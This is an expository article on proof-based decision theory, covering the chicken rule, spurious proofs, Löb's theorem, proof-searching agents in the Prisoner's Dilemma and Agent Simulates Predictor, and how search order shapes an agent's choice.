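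These models prevent S from proving every conditional about the inferior actions. In five-and-ten with 5 checked first, A takes the five only in models where S is inconsistent. Without such models, S would prove A ≠ 5, and therefore every conditional about taking the five. But S can't prove "if A takes 5, the utility is 0", because that conditional is false in those models, where U runs as usual and pays 5 to an agent that takes the five.

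The order of the checks therefore affects what can be proved about an agent, even when S is sound and no check succeeds. Suppose two agents want only money and use PA, but the first checks 5 before 10 and the second checks 10 before 5. Both take the ten. But PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, the first takes the five and the second takes the ten, so PA cannot prove that the two agents act alike.

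## Two agents with the chicken rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Suppose an agent A gets these payoffs, and the other player's payoffs follow the same pattern:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| A defects | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets a higher score by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get only 1 if they both defect, compared with 3 if they both cooperate. An agent that searches for proofs treats the other player as part of the world program U, so A's choice depends on what S can prove about that player.

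### Exact copies

Suppose the other player runs the same program as A. U then calls A twice and looks up the payoff. As in Newcomb's problem, S can prove that both calls return the same value, so only two of the four cells in the payoff table remain. S proves "if A = C, then U = 3" and "if A = D, then U = 1". If S is sound, the chicken rule ensures that S proves no other utility for either action, so A and its copy both cooperate. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* mentions this result in one line, and a commenter there calls the case of identical programs with identical payoffs trivial.

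The agent has to prove that it faces a copy of itself, and an agent that skips this proof can wrongly defect. One commenter's agent replaces only the explicit calls to itself in U, so it misses a copy that appears there under another name. It then computes how the copy would play against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects. The copy defects against both, so the agent defects too. The commenter's revised agent first tries to prove which other programs in U give the same output as it does, and replaces those as well.

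### Players that differ only in whose payoff counts

The players in most games are not quite copies, because each maximises its own payoff. Nisan allowed for this by giving the agent two inputs, the world and a number identifying which player it is. The proof that both players act alike must then rely on how they decide.

Nisan's agent first applies the chicken rule, checking defection before cooperation. If the rule doesn't trigger, the agent cooperates if PA proves that cooperating yields some payoff a and defecting yields some smaller payoff b. Otherwise it defects. The payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Nisan's Proposition 3 is that both players cooperate if PA+1 is consistent, which is the usual assumption for an agent with two actions.

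The first proof used Löb's theorem. If PA proves that the players act alike, it also proves that each gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Both then cooperate, unless a chicken check succeeds first. In that case they still act alike, because they check the actions in the same order. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that the players act alike, they act alike". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they act alike.

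Slepnev commented that a properly defined agent should not need Löb's theorem here, and Nisan later posted a proof without it:

1. Assume that PA+1 is consistent, so no chicken check succeeds, and suppose that player 0 cooperates. PA must have proved that cooperating pays player 0 more than defecting.
2. Cooperating can pay only 1 or −1, and defecting only 2 or 0. The proved values must therefore be 1 and 0, since any others would let PA rule out one of the actions.
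3. These values mean that player 1 makes the same move as player 0. PA has therefore proved that they act alike, and it follows that cooperating pays player 1 more too. Player 1 cooperates.
4. The same argument works from player 1 to player 0, so the players act alike if PA+1 is consistent.
5. If PA is inconsistent, both defect. If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, both cooperate. They act alike in these cases too.
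6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so it proves that the players act alike. If PA+1 is consistent, both therefore cooperate.

Proposition 4 swaps the roles of C and D in the payoffs, so that both players do well if both choose D. Under the same assumption, the agents again reach the good outcome, but this was harder to prove. The agent chooses C if it finds a proof that C gives a higher payoff, and D only if no such proof exists, so Nisan had to show that PA does not prove this. The proposition remained a conjecture until it was proved with the second method.

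In the difficult case, PA would prove that the players always make opposite moves. With the exchanged payoffs, each player would then expect 2 from C and −1 from D, so both would choose C and act alike. PA can therefore prove that the players act alike in every case, and if PA+1 is consistent, PA cannot also prove that they make opposite moves.

Nisan left open how well the agent does when the two players have different payoffs. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* rated that problem very difficult, and the case where the players run different programs only moderately difficult.

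### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

In March 2013 a LessWrong user called Karl showed that the order in which A checks its actions can matter even when S is sound. A reader of Slepnev's post had earlier asked what A returns if S rules out both actions. The answer was that A returns whichever it checks first, and that the order does not matter because S can rule out both only if it is unsound.

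Karl's example has two of Slepnev's three-step agents, A and A′, which give up if there is an action for which S proves no utility. Both use PA. They are identical except that A checks D before C and A′ checks C before D. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but when they play each other, A gives up. U is A's payoff, and U′ is the payoff of A′.

1. In models where PA is inconsistent, each agent takes the action it checks first, so A defects and A′ cooperates. U is 5 and U′ is 0.
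2. PA proves only statements that hold in all its models. The only utility it can prove for A's defecting is therefore 5, and the only one it can prove for the cooperation of A′ is 0.
3. Suppose A finds a utility for both its actions. The 5 for defecting is the highest payoff in the game, so A defects. Since PA is sound, A really gets 5, which means that A′ cooperates.
4. But A′ does not cooperate. The most it can find for cooperating is 0, and any utility that PA can prove for its defecting is higher. A′ either defects or gives up.
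5. A therefore does not find a utility for both actions, and it gives up.

A′ gives up too, by the same argument with the roles reversed. In models where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, each agent takes the action it checks second, so A cooperates and A′ defects.

Two agents that defect by default, like Nisan's, would not give up here. But neither could find a proof that cooperating yields more utility, so both would defect and get 1 instead of 3.

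The two agents differ only in what they do if a chicken check succeeds, which never happens. This difference still prevents cooperation, because a check does succeed in some models of PA.

### What the agent can prove about the first action it checks

Karl generalized from the example. In any model where S is inconsistent, A takes a₁, the action it checks first, and U has some value u₀. The statement "if A = a₁, then U = u" is false in that model unless u is u₀. So u₀ is the only utility S can prove for a₁, and if two such models give different values, S can't prove any. Karl thought this was a huge problem for the approach.

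It did no harm in Newcomb's problem because U depends on S only through A. Suppose A checks one-boxing first. In models where S is inconsistent, both calls to A return 1, the predictor fills the second box, and U is 1,000,000, which is also what one-boxing pays in the ordinary numbers. The same holds in five-and-ten.

Problems arise when another part of U also depends on what S proves. A′ consults the same oracle as A, so it too behaves differently where S is inconsistent. The behaviour of an exact copy of A changes in the same way as A's, so S can still prove that the two match.

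### Attempted repairs

Slepnev replied that the original claim covered only identical agents. If the other player is a version of you with an innocent-looking change, and you cannot prove it won't exploit you, it is not obvious that you should cooperate. Slepnev thought one could construct families of different agents that all cooperate with each other. But UDT looks for exact correlates of the agent in the world, so it is essentially a theory for one player. Slepnev suspected that games between different agents needed a big new idea.

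A reader tried to do without the chicken rule. The reader proposed a stronger oracle to remove the time limit from the agent that looks for lower bounds on utility. This oracle reports the final output of a program that may keep revising its answer. The agent would use it to survey all theorems of the form "if A = a, then U ≥ u" and take the action with the highest u. If there were no highest u, the agent would return an error.

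Karl showed that this agent can always return an error. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA proves that A takes none of its actions, so it proves every lower bound for every action. No bound is the highest, so the agent returns an error. PA can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error. The agent therefore returns an error however simple the decision problem is.

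The reader conceded the point and saw no way to fix it without something like the chicken rule. The next suggestion was to keep the rule but have the agent take the first action that a theorem of PA rules out, much like the modified rule that needs only plain consistency. The reader asked whether two agents that searched the theorems in different orders would have the same problem.

Karl answered that it depends on how different the orders are. The agents can still cooperate if PA proves that, whenever it rules out actions for both of them, the first theorem each agent reaches rules out the same action. Otherwise, they make different moves in some model of PA, and the counterexample applies again. Karl added that no version of the rule can avoid the underlying difficulty, because there will always be a model of PA in which PA proves everything, and what the agent can prove will always depend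 on what happens in that model.

### An opponent that cooperates only if the moves match

Before Karl's example, a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked how A would play against an agent B that cooperates if and only if the other player makes the same move. Slepnev took this to mean that B cooperates if S proves A = B, and argued that A would give up and B would defect. Slepnev inferred that S cannot prove A = B because it cannot prove that A will get past the chicken rule.

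The reader objected that this argument would apply to any opponent, including A itself, although S can prove A = A. Slepnev agreed that the argument failed and, while trying to repair it, found the proof that the first check succeeds only if S is inconsistent. Slepnev concluded that if one player plays chicken, all of them do. This isn't enough for cooperation, because the two agents in Karl's pair play chicken in the same models but make different moves there.

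The reader also noticed that B's definition cannot be taken literally. Against a program that always defects, B would have to cooperate if it defects and defect if it cooperates. The reader therefore redefined B to cooperate if S proves both "if A = C, then B = C" and "if A = D, then B = D", and considered several versions of what B does otherwise. One version defects whenever either proof is missing. Another gives up if S can neither prove nor refute one of the conditionals. The reader expected the second version to cooperate with A because it works so similarly to A, and took this as some evidence that the first would too. Slepnev thought the conclusions might be right but found the proofs vague, and the exchange ended without an answer.

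Karl's method shows that the reader's guess is wrong for the B that defects whenever a proof is missing. Let S be PA, and suppose A checks D first. In models where PA is inconsistent, A defects, while B finds both of its proofs and cooperates. The conditional "if A = D, then B = D" is false in those models, so PA does not prove it, and so B defects. The only utility PA can prove for A's defecting is again 5. If A found a utility for both actions, it would defect and get 5, which requires B to cooperate. Since B defects, A does not find both utilities and gives up.

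The outcome is the same if A checks C first. In models where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, A defects. In these models PA also proves that A and B both cooperate, so B has both of the proofs it needs and cooperates. The same conditional is false, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Slepnev's original answer was therefore correct for this version of B, although the argument for it was incorrect.

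## Agents that can search only a limited number of proofs

An agent without an oracle has to search for proofs itself, and at some point it must stop searching and act. Its program therefore halts, and S can prove what any halting program returns. The proof describes the computer's state at the start and after each step until the output appears. So the chicken rule can at most keep the agent from finding a proof of its decision before it acts.

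The main danger comes from short proofs that reach the decision by a general argument, like the nine-line derivation in the five-and-ten problem. The step-by-step proof is less of a danger because it is longer than the run it describes. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) noted that the obvious way to write such a proof is to copy out the contents of the machine's memory after every step. If a run lasts 1,000 steps and gradually fills 1,000 places in memory, the proof may need about a million symbols, and an agent that decides after 1,000 steps has no time to read them.

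Limiting the length of proofs does not get rid of such arguments. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It measures length in characters, because even a three-line proof can have a first line too long for any computer to store. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of the theorem's conclusion must be than the proof of its premise. So there is no known general formula for how far an agent can search before it finds its first spurious proof.

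### A valid proof that makes the agent choose badly

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this kind, and others asked for a formal example. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) gives one in which the agent gets a proof from another program, Q. The agent checks the proof, so an invalid one cannot mislead it.

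```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5   else:  return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that some action a is best:  return a
    otherwise decide in some other way
```

Here "a is best" means that for some number u, the utility is u if the agent takes a, and at most u if it does not. A proof cannot contain its own full text, so P refers to A(P) indirectly as A(Q()), where Q is the program that produces P.

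Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it does not, the utility is at most 5". Q searches through all proofs in S until it finds a proof of X, then gives that proof to the agent. If X has a proof, Q finds it, and the agent accepts it and takes action 1, which makes X true. S can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem S proves X. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5, although the other action would have given it 10.

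A commenter on the post (also published as *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher*) observed that Q differs from a normal search only in ignoring non-spurious proofs. That bias is enough to make the conclusion of the preferred spurious proof true.

A programmer could build such a bias by accident, for example by starting the search with actions likely to have short proofs. If U does a long calculation before it returns the 10, that search may find the spurious proof first, as can happen in five-and-ten when the world program is hard to analyse. Slepnev added that if the long calculation ends in 0 instead of 10, action 1 really is best, and the agent may choose it because of a spurious proof. A good result in one problem is therefore weak evidence that the agent compared its actions properly.

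### The chicken rule with a limit

Nesov proposed the finite diagonal step, a version of the rule for agents without oracles. It relies on knowing when the agent will decide. In Newcomb's problem, the honest proofs of the two payoffs don't depend on how the agent works, so a programmer can write them out and measure the length, L, of the longer one. If the agent reads proofs in order of length, it has a value for both actions by the time it has read every proof up to length L, so only spurious proofs no longer than L can affect it.

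Suppose L is 10,000 characters, and suppose S also has a spurious proof of at most 10,000 characters that one-boxing brings nothing.

1. The honest proof and the spurious proof, written one after the other, take up at most 20,000 characters.
2. Together they show that if A takes one box, U is both 1,000,000 and 0. U returns only one number, so A does not take one box. Say that these last lines need 500 characters.
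3. S therefore has a proof of at most 20,500 characters that A does not take one box.

Now suppose the agent first reads every proof of up to 20,500 characters and immediately takes any action that one of them proves it won't take. If the spurious proof existed, the agent would find the proof in line 3 and take one box, so S would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if S is sound, so the spurious proof does not exist. The same argument rules out proofs of every other wrong value, for either action. The agent then reads the proofs of up to 10,000 characters again, finds the two correct values and takes one box.

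A rule that covered only proofs of up to 10,000 characters would not be enough. It would keep the agent from finding a disproof of its action within that limit, but a spurious conditional could have a proof within the limit and lead to a disproof that exceeds it. Spurious proofs longer than 10,000 characters may well exist, but the agent does not use them to determine utilities.

With a limited search, it is also enough to assume that S is consistent, however many actions the agent has. With an oracle, S could not prove that a check had failed, so each further action on the agent's list needed a stronger assumption about S. A limited check is a finite computation, so S can prove its result whether it succeeds or fails. If the rule ever made A take an action, S would prove both that A takes it and that A does not, which a consistent S cannot do. Even an agent that uses PA with the false axiom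 "PA is inconsistent" takes the ten-dollar bill in five-and-ten, where the version with an oracle could take the five.

Nobody could run this agent, though. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, the number of texts of up to 20,500 characters has almost 35,000 digits. Doubling the maximum length roughly squares the number of texts the agent has to check, so applying the rule takes far longer than the search for utilities that it protects.

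The limit has to apply to every proof the agent acts on. Suppose Slepnev's agent applied the rule to proofs of up to 20,500 characters but still accepted proofs of any length from Q. The rule finds nothing, and S can prove this by working through the whole search, so the earlier argument still shows that X is provable. The proof of X is enormous, but Q has no time limit, so the agent again gets 5. To be safe, the agent must also refuse proofs from Q above some fixed length, and the rule must cover proofs up to that length plus the length of the honest proof about the other action, plus a few more lines.

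### Whether lengthening the search moves the target

A commenter, endoself, objected that the limit is part of the agent's program, so raising it changes the program, which may lengthen the proofs about the agent and so change L. For some agents, no limit might be high enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible. In the Newcomb example L does not depend on the limit, but in other problems it could. The programmer then needs a value of L that remains an upper bound even after they set the rule to cover proofs up to slightly more than twice that length.

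Whether such a value exists depends on what the honest proofs must include. If they only quote the agent's code, raising the limit barely lengthens them, since 20,500 has as many digits as 10,500. But an honest proof may have to follow the agent's computation step by step, perhaps because the payoff depends on how long the agent takes. It must then describe the chicken rule's search, which reads every proof of up to 2L characters. That description is much longer than L, so the proof cannot have length L or less, whatever L is. Endoself's objection then succeeds unless someone finds a shorter argument that avoids the simulation.

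### An agent that pictures its choice

Chris Leong, who works on counterfactuals, described two cases that seem to get around the rule. In the first, an agent choosing between the five and the ten pictures the number it is about to choose just before choosing, and pictures no number at any other time. Using brain scans and knowledge of how it works, the agent might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. It can also prove from the same information that if it chooses 10, it will first picture 10. Assuming that it chooses 10 then leads to a contradiction, because it would picture both numbers but it pictures only one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can prove that choosing 10 would give it any utility. Leong concluded that the chicken rule does not prevent this, since the agent has proved only what it will picture and nothing about what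 it will choose.

But the proofs do rule out an action. If S proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that it would picture 10 before choosing 10, then S can prove "A ≠ 10" in one more short step. An agent with a provability oracle checks whether S has any proof of "A ≠ 10", so it would take the ten and make that statement false. A sound S therefore cannot prove both premises.

The same holds for the limited rule, because the calculation with L = 10,000 did not depend on where the spurious conditional came from. If the agent could derive a false value for the ten from facts about its mental picture in at most 10,000 characters, adding the honest proof would give a disproof of the action in at most 20,500, and the agent would find it. Leong's case is a problem only if the rule's limit is too short, or if the agent looks for a disproof only among statements it has already written down and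 does not take the extra step of deriving one.

The rule does limit what S can prove about the picture. If S is sound and proves that the picture always matches the choice, it cannot also prove that the picture will be 5. For the match to hold, the agent must run the rule before it forms the picture. Otherwise it might picture 5 and then take the ten. The brain scans do not change this. An agent that accepts the scan readings as extra axioms must run the rule on the resulting stronger system. If the readings then implied that it would picture 5, it would take the ten, and either the readings or the supposed match would be wrong.

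Leong's second case replaces the picture with a perfect predictor. The scans and the details of how the predictor works might allow a proof that it will predict 5, again without a prior proof about the choice. If the agent chose 10, the predictor would have predicted 10, which leads to the same contradiction. The reply is also the same, because the prediction of 5 and the predictor's perfect accuracy together rule out choosing 10. But this predictor may be a program that the agent can run. S can then prove the prediction by going through the program's steps, and if S also proves that the predictor is always right, the chicken rule makes the agent do the opposite of what was predicted. So the predictor cannot be both provably perfect and fast enough for this agent to check its prediction before acting.

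### A chooser who wants to prove the predictor wrong

Two philosophers and a scientist had argued about this conflict in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a chooser to whom doing something a predictor does not expect is worth more than the difference between the best and worst available options. The chooser knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to act.

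Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the chooser will take option a. The chooser works out the same thing and takes another option, so the prediction is wrong. Scriven concluded that the information either contains an error or implies no prediction. The predictor might still guess right, but would have no grounds for confidence. The argument also applies to computers, since it is easy to program one to defy a prediction.

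The chicken rule works in a similar way, but it also defies weaker predictions. Someone with ten options who learns of a forecast that they will take the third can refute it by taking any of the other nine. The chicken rule also responds to the forecast "you will not take the third", which the agent can refute only by taking the third. With two options, the two policies are equivalent. Scriven noted that a chooser can be sure of defying several predictors at once only if there are fewer predictors than options, because otherwise their forecasts may cover every option. An agent with the chicken rule has only one predictor to defy, its own S. But if S is unsound, it may rule out several actions at once, and the agent can then refute only one of those predictions.

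Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that the argument depends on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. If the predictor lacks the time or computing power to finish, its failure doesn't show that the choice is unpredictable in principle, and if the chooser lacks them, it can't find out which prediction to defy. But how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. For any given chooser, a predictor can in principle calculate enough, and for any given predictor, a chooser can too, but it doesn't follow that both can calculate enough when they face each other. For example, if each works by simulating the other, each needs more time than the other, so they can't both finish.

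Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept the hidden premise, and they took the strange conclusion it leads to as a reason to reject it. They also considered a chooser who can delay the choice for as long as necessary. If a chooser can have unlimited time, so can a predictor, and each would continue calculating until it finished. If either finished, the other eventually could too, and the hidden premise would be true. So if the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson did not grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

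Their reply fits both versions of the chicken rule well. The limited rule makes an agent unpredictable to anyone who searches the proofs in S up to the same limit, but a predictor with more time can simulate the whole agent and get the right answer. With an oracle, the agent gets the result of an endless search in one step, which is the ability Lewis and Richardson refused to allow. That ability is why only the agent with the oracle can leave S with no proof of its decision.

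### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent may do worse because it has more computing power than its predictor. Gary Drescher proposed a problem in April 2010 to show this, drawing on Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. *Example decision theory problem* (Slepnev, 2011) made it public under the name "Agent Simulates Predictor". It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn whether the second box is full. The contents then look like a fixed fact that its choice can't affect, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this general argument, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that could not simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

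*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* contains a precise version of the problem in which the predictor foresees the agent's choice and yet the agent treats the prediction as independent of that choice. Some readers had thought that these two conditions contradicted each other. The predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length, while the agent can search all proofs in PA. The agent goes through the payoffs $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in that order, looking for a proof that some action brings that amount, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

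The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its outcome by working through each step. If the predictor expects one box, PA proves that taking both brings $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If the predictor expects two, PA proves that taking both brings $1,000, and the agent takes both because it finds no proof of a higher payoff. ZFC has a short proof of all this because it proves that PA is sound. The predictor finds that proof, correctly predicts two-boxing and leaves the second box empty.

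The chicken rule doesn't help here. If Slepnev's agent with a provability oracle faces the same problem, with PA as S, then PA proves that the second box is empty, and hence that taking one box yields $0 and taking both yields $1,000. Neither fact rules out an action, because PA cannot prove that the predictor is right. The rule ensures that PA proves only one value for each action, but the value it proves for one-boxing is the harmful one. A commenter on the 2015 post found this more worrying than a case in which PA proved both $0 and $1,000,000 for one-boxing, or neither. One could also argue that an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor is right to take both boxes.

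The same post shows that the agent takes one box if it can prove that the predictor will be right. It can do so when it searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length and the predictor searches all of PA. The agent then proves that one-boxing brings $1,000,000. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* obtains both this result and the earlier failure for agents and predictors with oracles of different strengths and no limits on their searches, so the failure does not depend on either side running out of time. It depends on whether the agent can prove that the prediction matches its choice or can only calculate what the prediction is.

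### Making the predictor's verdict unpredictable

Nesov suggested applying the diagonal step to the predictor. The predictor uses its small resources to look for a proof that the agent takes one box, and it fills the second box only if it finds such a proof. The agent first runs S for M steps. If it proves in that time that the predictor will predict one-boxing, it takes both boxes.

The agent is meant never to carry out this threat. The predictor expects one-boxing only if it has proved that the agent will take one box. If the agent could prove within M steps that the predictor will expect one-boxing, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would have proved a falsehood. So if the predictor's proofs are reliable, the agent finds no such proof. It might still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have expected this. Nesov wanted the agent to be able to predict the predictor's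 conclusion only given its own action, as with the contents of the second box for the agent with an oracle.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply expect two-boxing, since the agent threatens to two-box. Nesov answered that the agent is not supposed to discover the predictor's verdict, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat. Wei Dai did not understand this answer and said that Slepnev didn't either. If the predictor expects one-boxing, a simulation of the predictor proves it, with a proof whose length is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that reads all proofs up to that length must find this one. Wei Dai could not see how the diagonal step would prevent this, except by making the predictor expect two-boxing.

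Nesov replied that the agent decides before it could finish simulating the predictor. M is far smaller than the agent's resources allow. Suppose the predictor runs for a billion steps and the agent could run for a trillion, but the agent checks and decides within a thousand. The predictor then has plenty of time to work out what the agent does, but the agent stops too soon to discover the verdict. This avoids the conflict that Lewis and Richardson found between predictor and chooser, because the agent does not try to finish the predictor's calculation.

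Deciding early helps only if the agent can find the right conditional proofs early. For example, it needs to prove that the second box will be empty if it takes both, which requires proving that the predictor never wrongly expects one-boxing. In the 2015 version with trust, the agent can prove this because ZFC proves that PA is sound. In Slepnev's version, the predictor has the stronger axioms. One reader called this unfair and pointed out that giving the agent an equivalent axiom about the predictor's consistency would make both systems inconsistent. Nesov's sketch does not specify which axioms each side has, so it does not resolve this difficulty.

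Wei Dai also objected that the agent cannot know which parts of the world are opponents whose verdicts it should make unpredictable, and that this might make the whole approach unworkable. Nesov replied that the essay did not offer a complete decision procedure, and suggested that perhaps the agent should make all sorts of events unpredictable, provided that it can still predict them given its own action. On this view, the agent controls an event if it cannot predict the event outright but can predict it given its action, and an agent would want to control as much as possible. Nesov left open whether an agent can make events in general unpredictable without also losing the conditional predictions.

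The first open problem in Nesov's essay is to formalise the proposal and prove that the agent takes one box and that the predictor expects it to. Nobody appears to have done so. At the end of November 2026, LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page listed eight posts on the problem, none with a title indicating such a proof. The one-boxing results from 2015 require the agent's axioms to be strong enough for it to trust its predictor, and do not use the diagonal step.

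## Agents that look for the best outcome first

The nine-line derivation in the five-and-ten problem works only if the agent tries the utility 0 for the ten before 10. With a different search order, the same agent takes the ten without any chicken rule. In 2014 Benson-Tilsen worked out how the search order determines what such an agent does, and concluded that only an agent that starts with the best outcome is sure to choose well. In the same year Slepnev described an agent that searches this way and has no separate chicken rule.

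### A model in which only the search order varies

The agent has finitely many numbered actions and a provability oracle for PA. The world program U meets the two conditions from the discussion of Newcomb's problem: the utility depends only on the action, and PA proves the utility that each action actually yields. Benson-Tilsen calls the second condition transparency.

For each action, the programmer fixes an order in which the agent tries the possible utilities. The agent then works in two steps.

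1. For each action a, go through the possible utilities y in the chosen order and ask the oracle whether PA proves "if A = a, then U = y". Record the first y for which the answer is yes.
2. Take the action with the highest recorded utility. If several actions tie, take the one with the highest number.

The search for each action ends even if there are infinitely many possible utilities, because PA proves the true utility and the agent eventually reaches it. The search orders are part of A's code, so PA can also prove statements about them.

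Let u(a) be the utility that action a really brings, and f(a) the utility that the agent tries first for a. Lemma 4.1 in the paper shows that the agent always records one of these two numbers. If it records something other than u(a), then PA proves two different utilities for a, and so proves A ≠ a. From this PA can prove every conditional that begins "if A = a", including "if A = a, then U = f(a)". The agent tries f(a) first, so it records f(a). The order of the other utilities makes no difference, so an agent that tries 0, 7, 3 and 10 for some action behaves like one that tries 0, 10, 7 and 3.

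### When the worse action wins

Suppose there are two actions, a better one, b, and a worse one, w. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, w dominates b if u(w) and f(w) are both higher than f(b). (As in step 2, a tie counts in favour of the action with the higher number.) The value the agent records for w, whether u(w) or f(w), then beats f(b). The agent takes w exactly when w dominates b.

One half of the proof is the five-and-ten derivation in general form. Let w dominate b.

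1. Suppose PA proves A ≠ b. The agent then records f(b) for b.
2. For w it records u(w) or f(w). Both beat f(b), so it takes w.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves A ≠ b, then A ≠ b".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ b, and the agent takes w.

For the other half, let w not dominate b, and suppose that the agent takes w anyway.

1. PA is sound, so what it proves about the action taken is true, and the agent has recorded u(w) for w.
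2. The agent recorded something lower for b. That cannot be u(b), since b is the better action, so it is f(b).
3. So u(w) is higher than f(b). Since w does not dominate b, f(w) must be lower than f(b).
4. PA can confirm that the agent records f(b) for b, because the agent tries f(b) first and a single proof is enough.
5. If PA proved A ≠ w, the agent would record f(w) for w. That loses to f(b), so the agent would not take w.
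6. PA can carry out step 5, so by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ w. But the agent takes w, and PA is sound, so this is impossible.

With more than two actions, an action is safe if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. The same two arguments show that the agent takes only safe actions. Two actions cannot both be safe, because the worse one would have to dominate the better one, which would then not be safe. So there is exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it (Theorem 4.5). Someone who knows f and u for every action can find the safe action without an oracle by going through the list once and keeping the winner of each comparison.

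Suppose a twenty-dollar bill lies next to the five and the ten. The agent tries the true utility first for the five and the ten, but 0 first for the twenty. The ten dominates the twenty, and the five does not dominate the ten, so the agent takes the ten.

### Five-and-ten with different search orders

In the original problem with two bills, suppose the agent tries 5 first for taking the five and 0 first for taking the ten. Both values for the five are 5, which is more than 0, so the five dominates the ten and the agent takes the five, as in the nine-line derivation. The starred steps hold because an agent with an oracle finds any proof that exists, and this one looks for the harmful proof first.

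If the agent tries 10 first for both actions, it immediately records 10 for taking the ten. If it took the five, it would have recorded the true value, 5, for that action. But then it would have chosen the ten, because 10 is higher. So it takes the ten.

The table gives the result for every combination, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible utilities and ties going to the ten.

| | Tries 0 first for the ten | Tries 5 first for the ten | Tries 10 first for the ten |
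|---|---|---|---|
| Tries 0 first for the five | takes 10 | takes 10 | takes 10 |
| Tries 5 first for the five | takes 5 | takes 10 | takes 10 |
| Tries 10 first for the five | takes 5 | takes 10 | takes 10 |

If ties go to the five instead, the agent fails in three more cases: when it tries 0 first for both, when it tries 5 first for both, and when it tries 10 first for the five and 5 first for the ten. Under either tie rule, it succeeds whenever it tries 10 first for the ten. A high starting point for the better action protects the agent, so a programmer who does not know which action is better has to give every action a high starting point.

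If the agent tries the lowest possible utility first for every action, the action that wins ties dominates all the others, and the agent takes it regardless of the payoffs.

### Why the search has to start at the top

An agent that tries the highest possible utility first for every action always takes an optimal action. Suppose it took an action w although another action b brings more utility. PA is sound, so the agent recorded u(w) for w. For b it recorded either u(b) or the highest possible utility, and both are higher than u(w), so it would not have taken w.

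By Corollary 4.6, no other search order gives this guarantee to a programmer who knows only the list of actions and the possible utilities. Suppose the agent tries a lower outcome first for at least one action, and let b be the action with the lowest f(b). The programmer cannot rule out a world in which u(b) > u(w) > f(b) for some other action w. Since f(b) is the lowest, f(w) is also higher than f(b). So w dominates b, and the agent takes w even though b would bring more.

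The proof needs a possible utility for w between f(b) and the top of the scale. Benson-Tilsen assumed that u(b) could be arbitrarily large, which is false if there is a highest possible utility, so there is one small exception. If the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, the action that wins ties can safely start at 5, as long as every other action starts at 10. Any worse action then brings at most 5, and it loses a tie at 5. The exception disappears if the scale has no highest value, or no next-highest one.

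### How this amounts to the chicken rule

If there is no highest possible utility, the agent can start with a symbol, ∞, that counts as higher than any number. U never returns ∞, so PA proves "if A = a, then U = ∞" exactly when it proves A ≠ a. The agent therefore starts by checking, for each action, whether PA proves that it won't take that action, as Slepnev's 2011 agent does in its first step. If PA does prove this, the agent records ∞ for that action, which no ordinary utility can beat.

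If PA proved that this agent would not take any of several actions, the agent would take the highest-numbered of them, just like an agent that applies the chicken rule from the last action to the first. The two agents behave alike in every case, so they need the same assumptions about PA, including the additional consistency assumption for each further action.

MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced the paper, called this strategy the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour "for this class of simple agents". The qualification is needed because the corollary compares only search orders for a single program. Benson-Tilsen described a different program for the same worlds that needs no special order. Since the utility depends only on the action, an agent could compute, for each action a, the value of U for a trivial program that always returns a. It would get the right value for every action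 without proving anything about itself. Benson-Tilsen set this design aside because the purpose was to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

Löb's theorem gives a condition that applies to agents of any design. If PA proves "if PA proves A ≠ a, then A ≠ a", then PA proves A ≠ a, and the agent never takes a, however good the outcome would be. An agent that avoids any action it has proved it will not take meets this condition for every action. The chicken rule avoids the problem by making the agent take any such action instead. The agent that evaluates trivial programs also avoids it, because it takes the best action without checking what PA proves about A.

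### Modal UDT

Slepnev's 2014 agent, modal UDT, is written in provability logic, a language with letters for statements, the ordinary logical connectives and □. An algorithm can decide any question in this language, so we don't need a real oracle to calculate what an agent written in it will do. The Alignment Forum now lists the post about modal UDT as cousin_it (2017), *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*.

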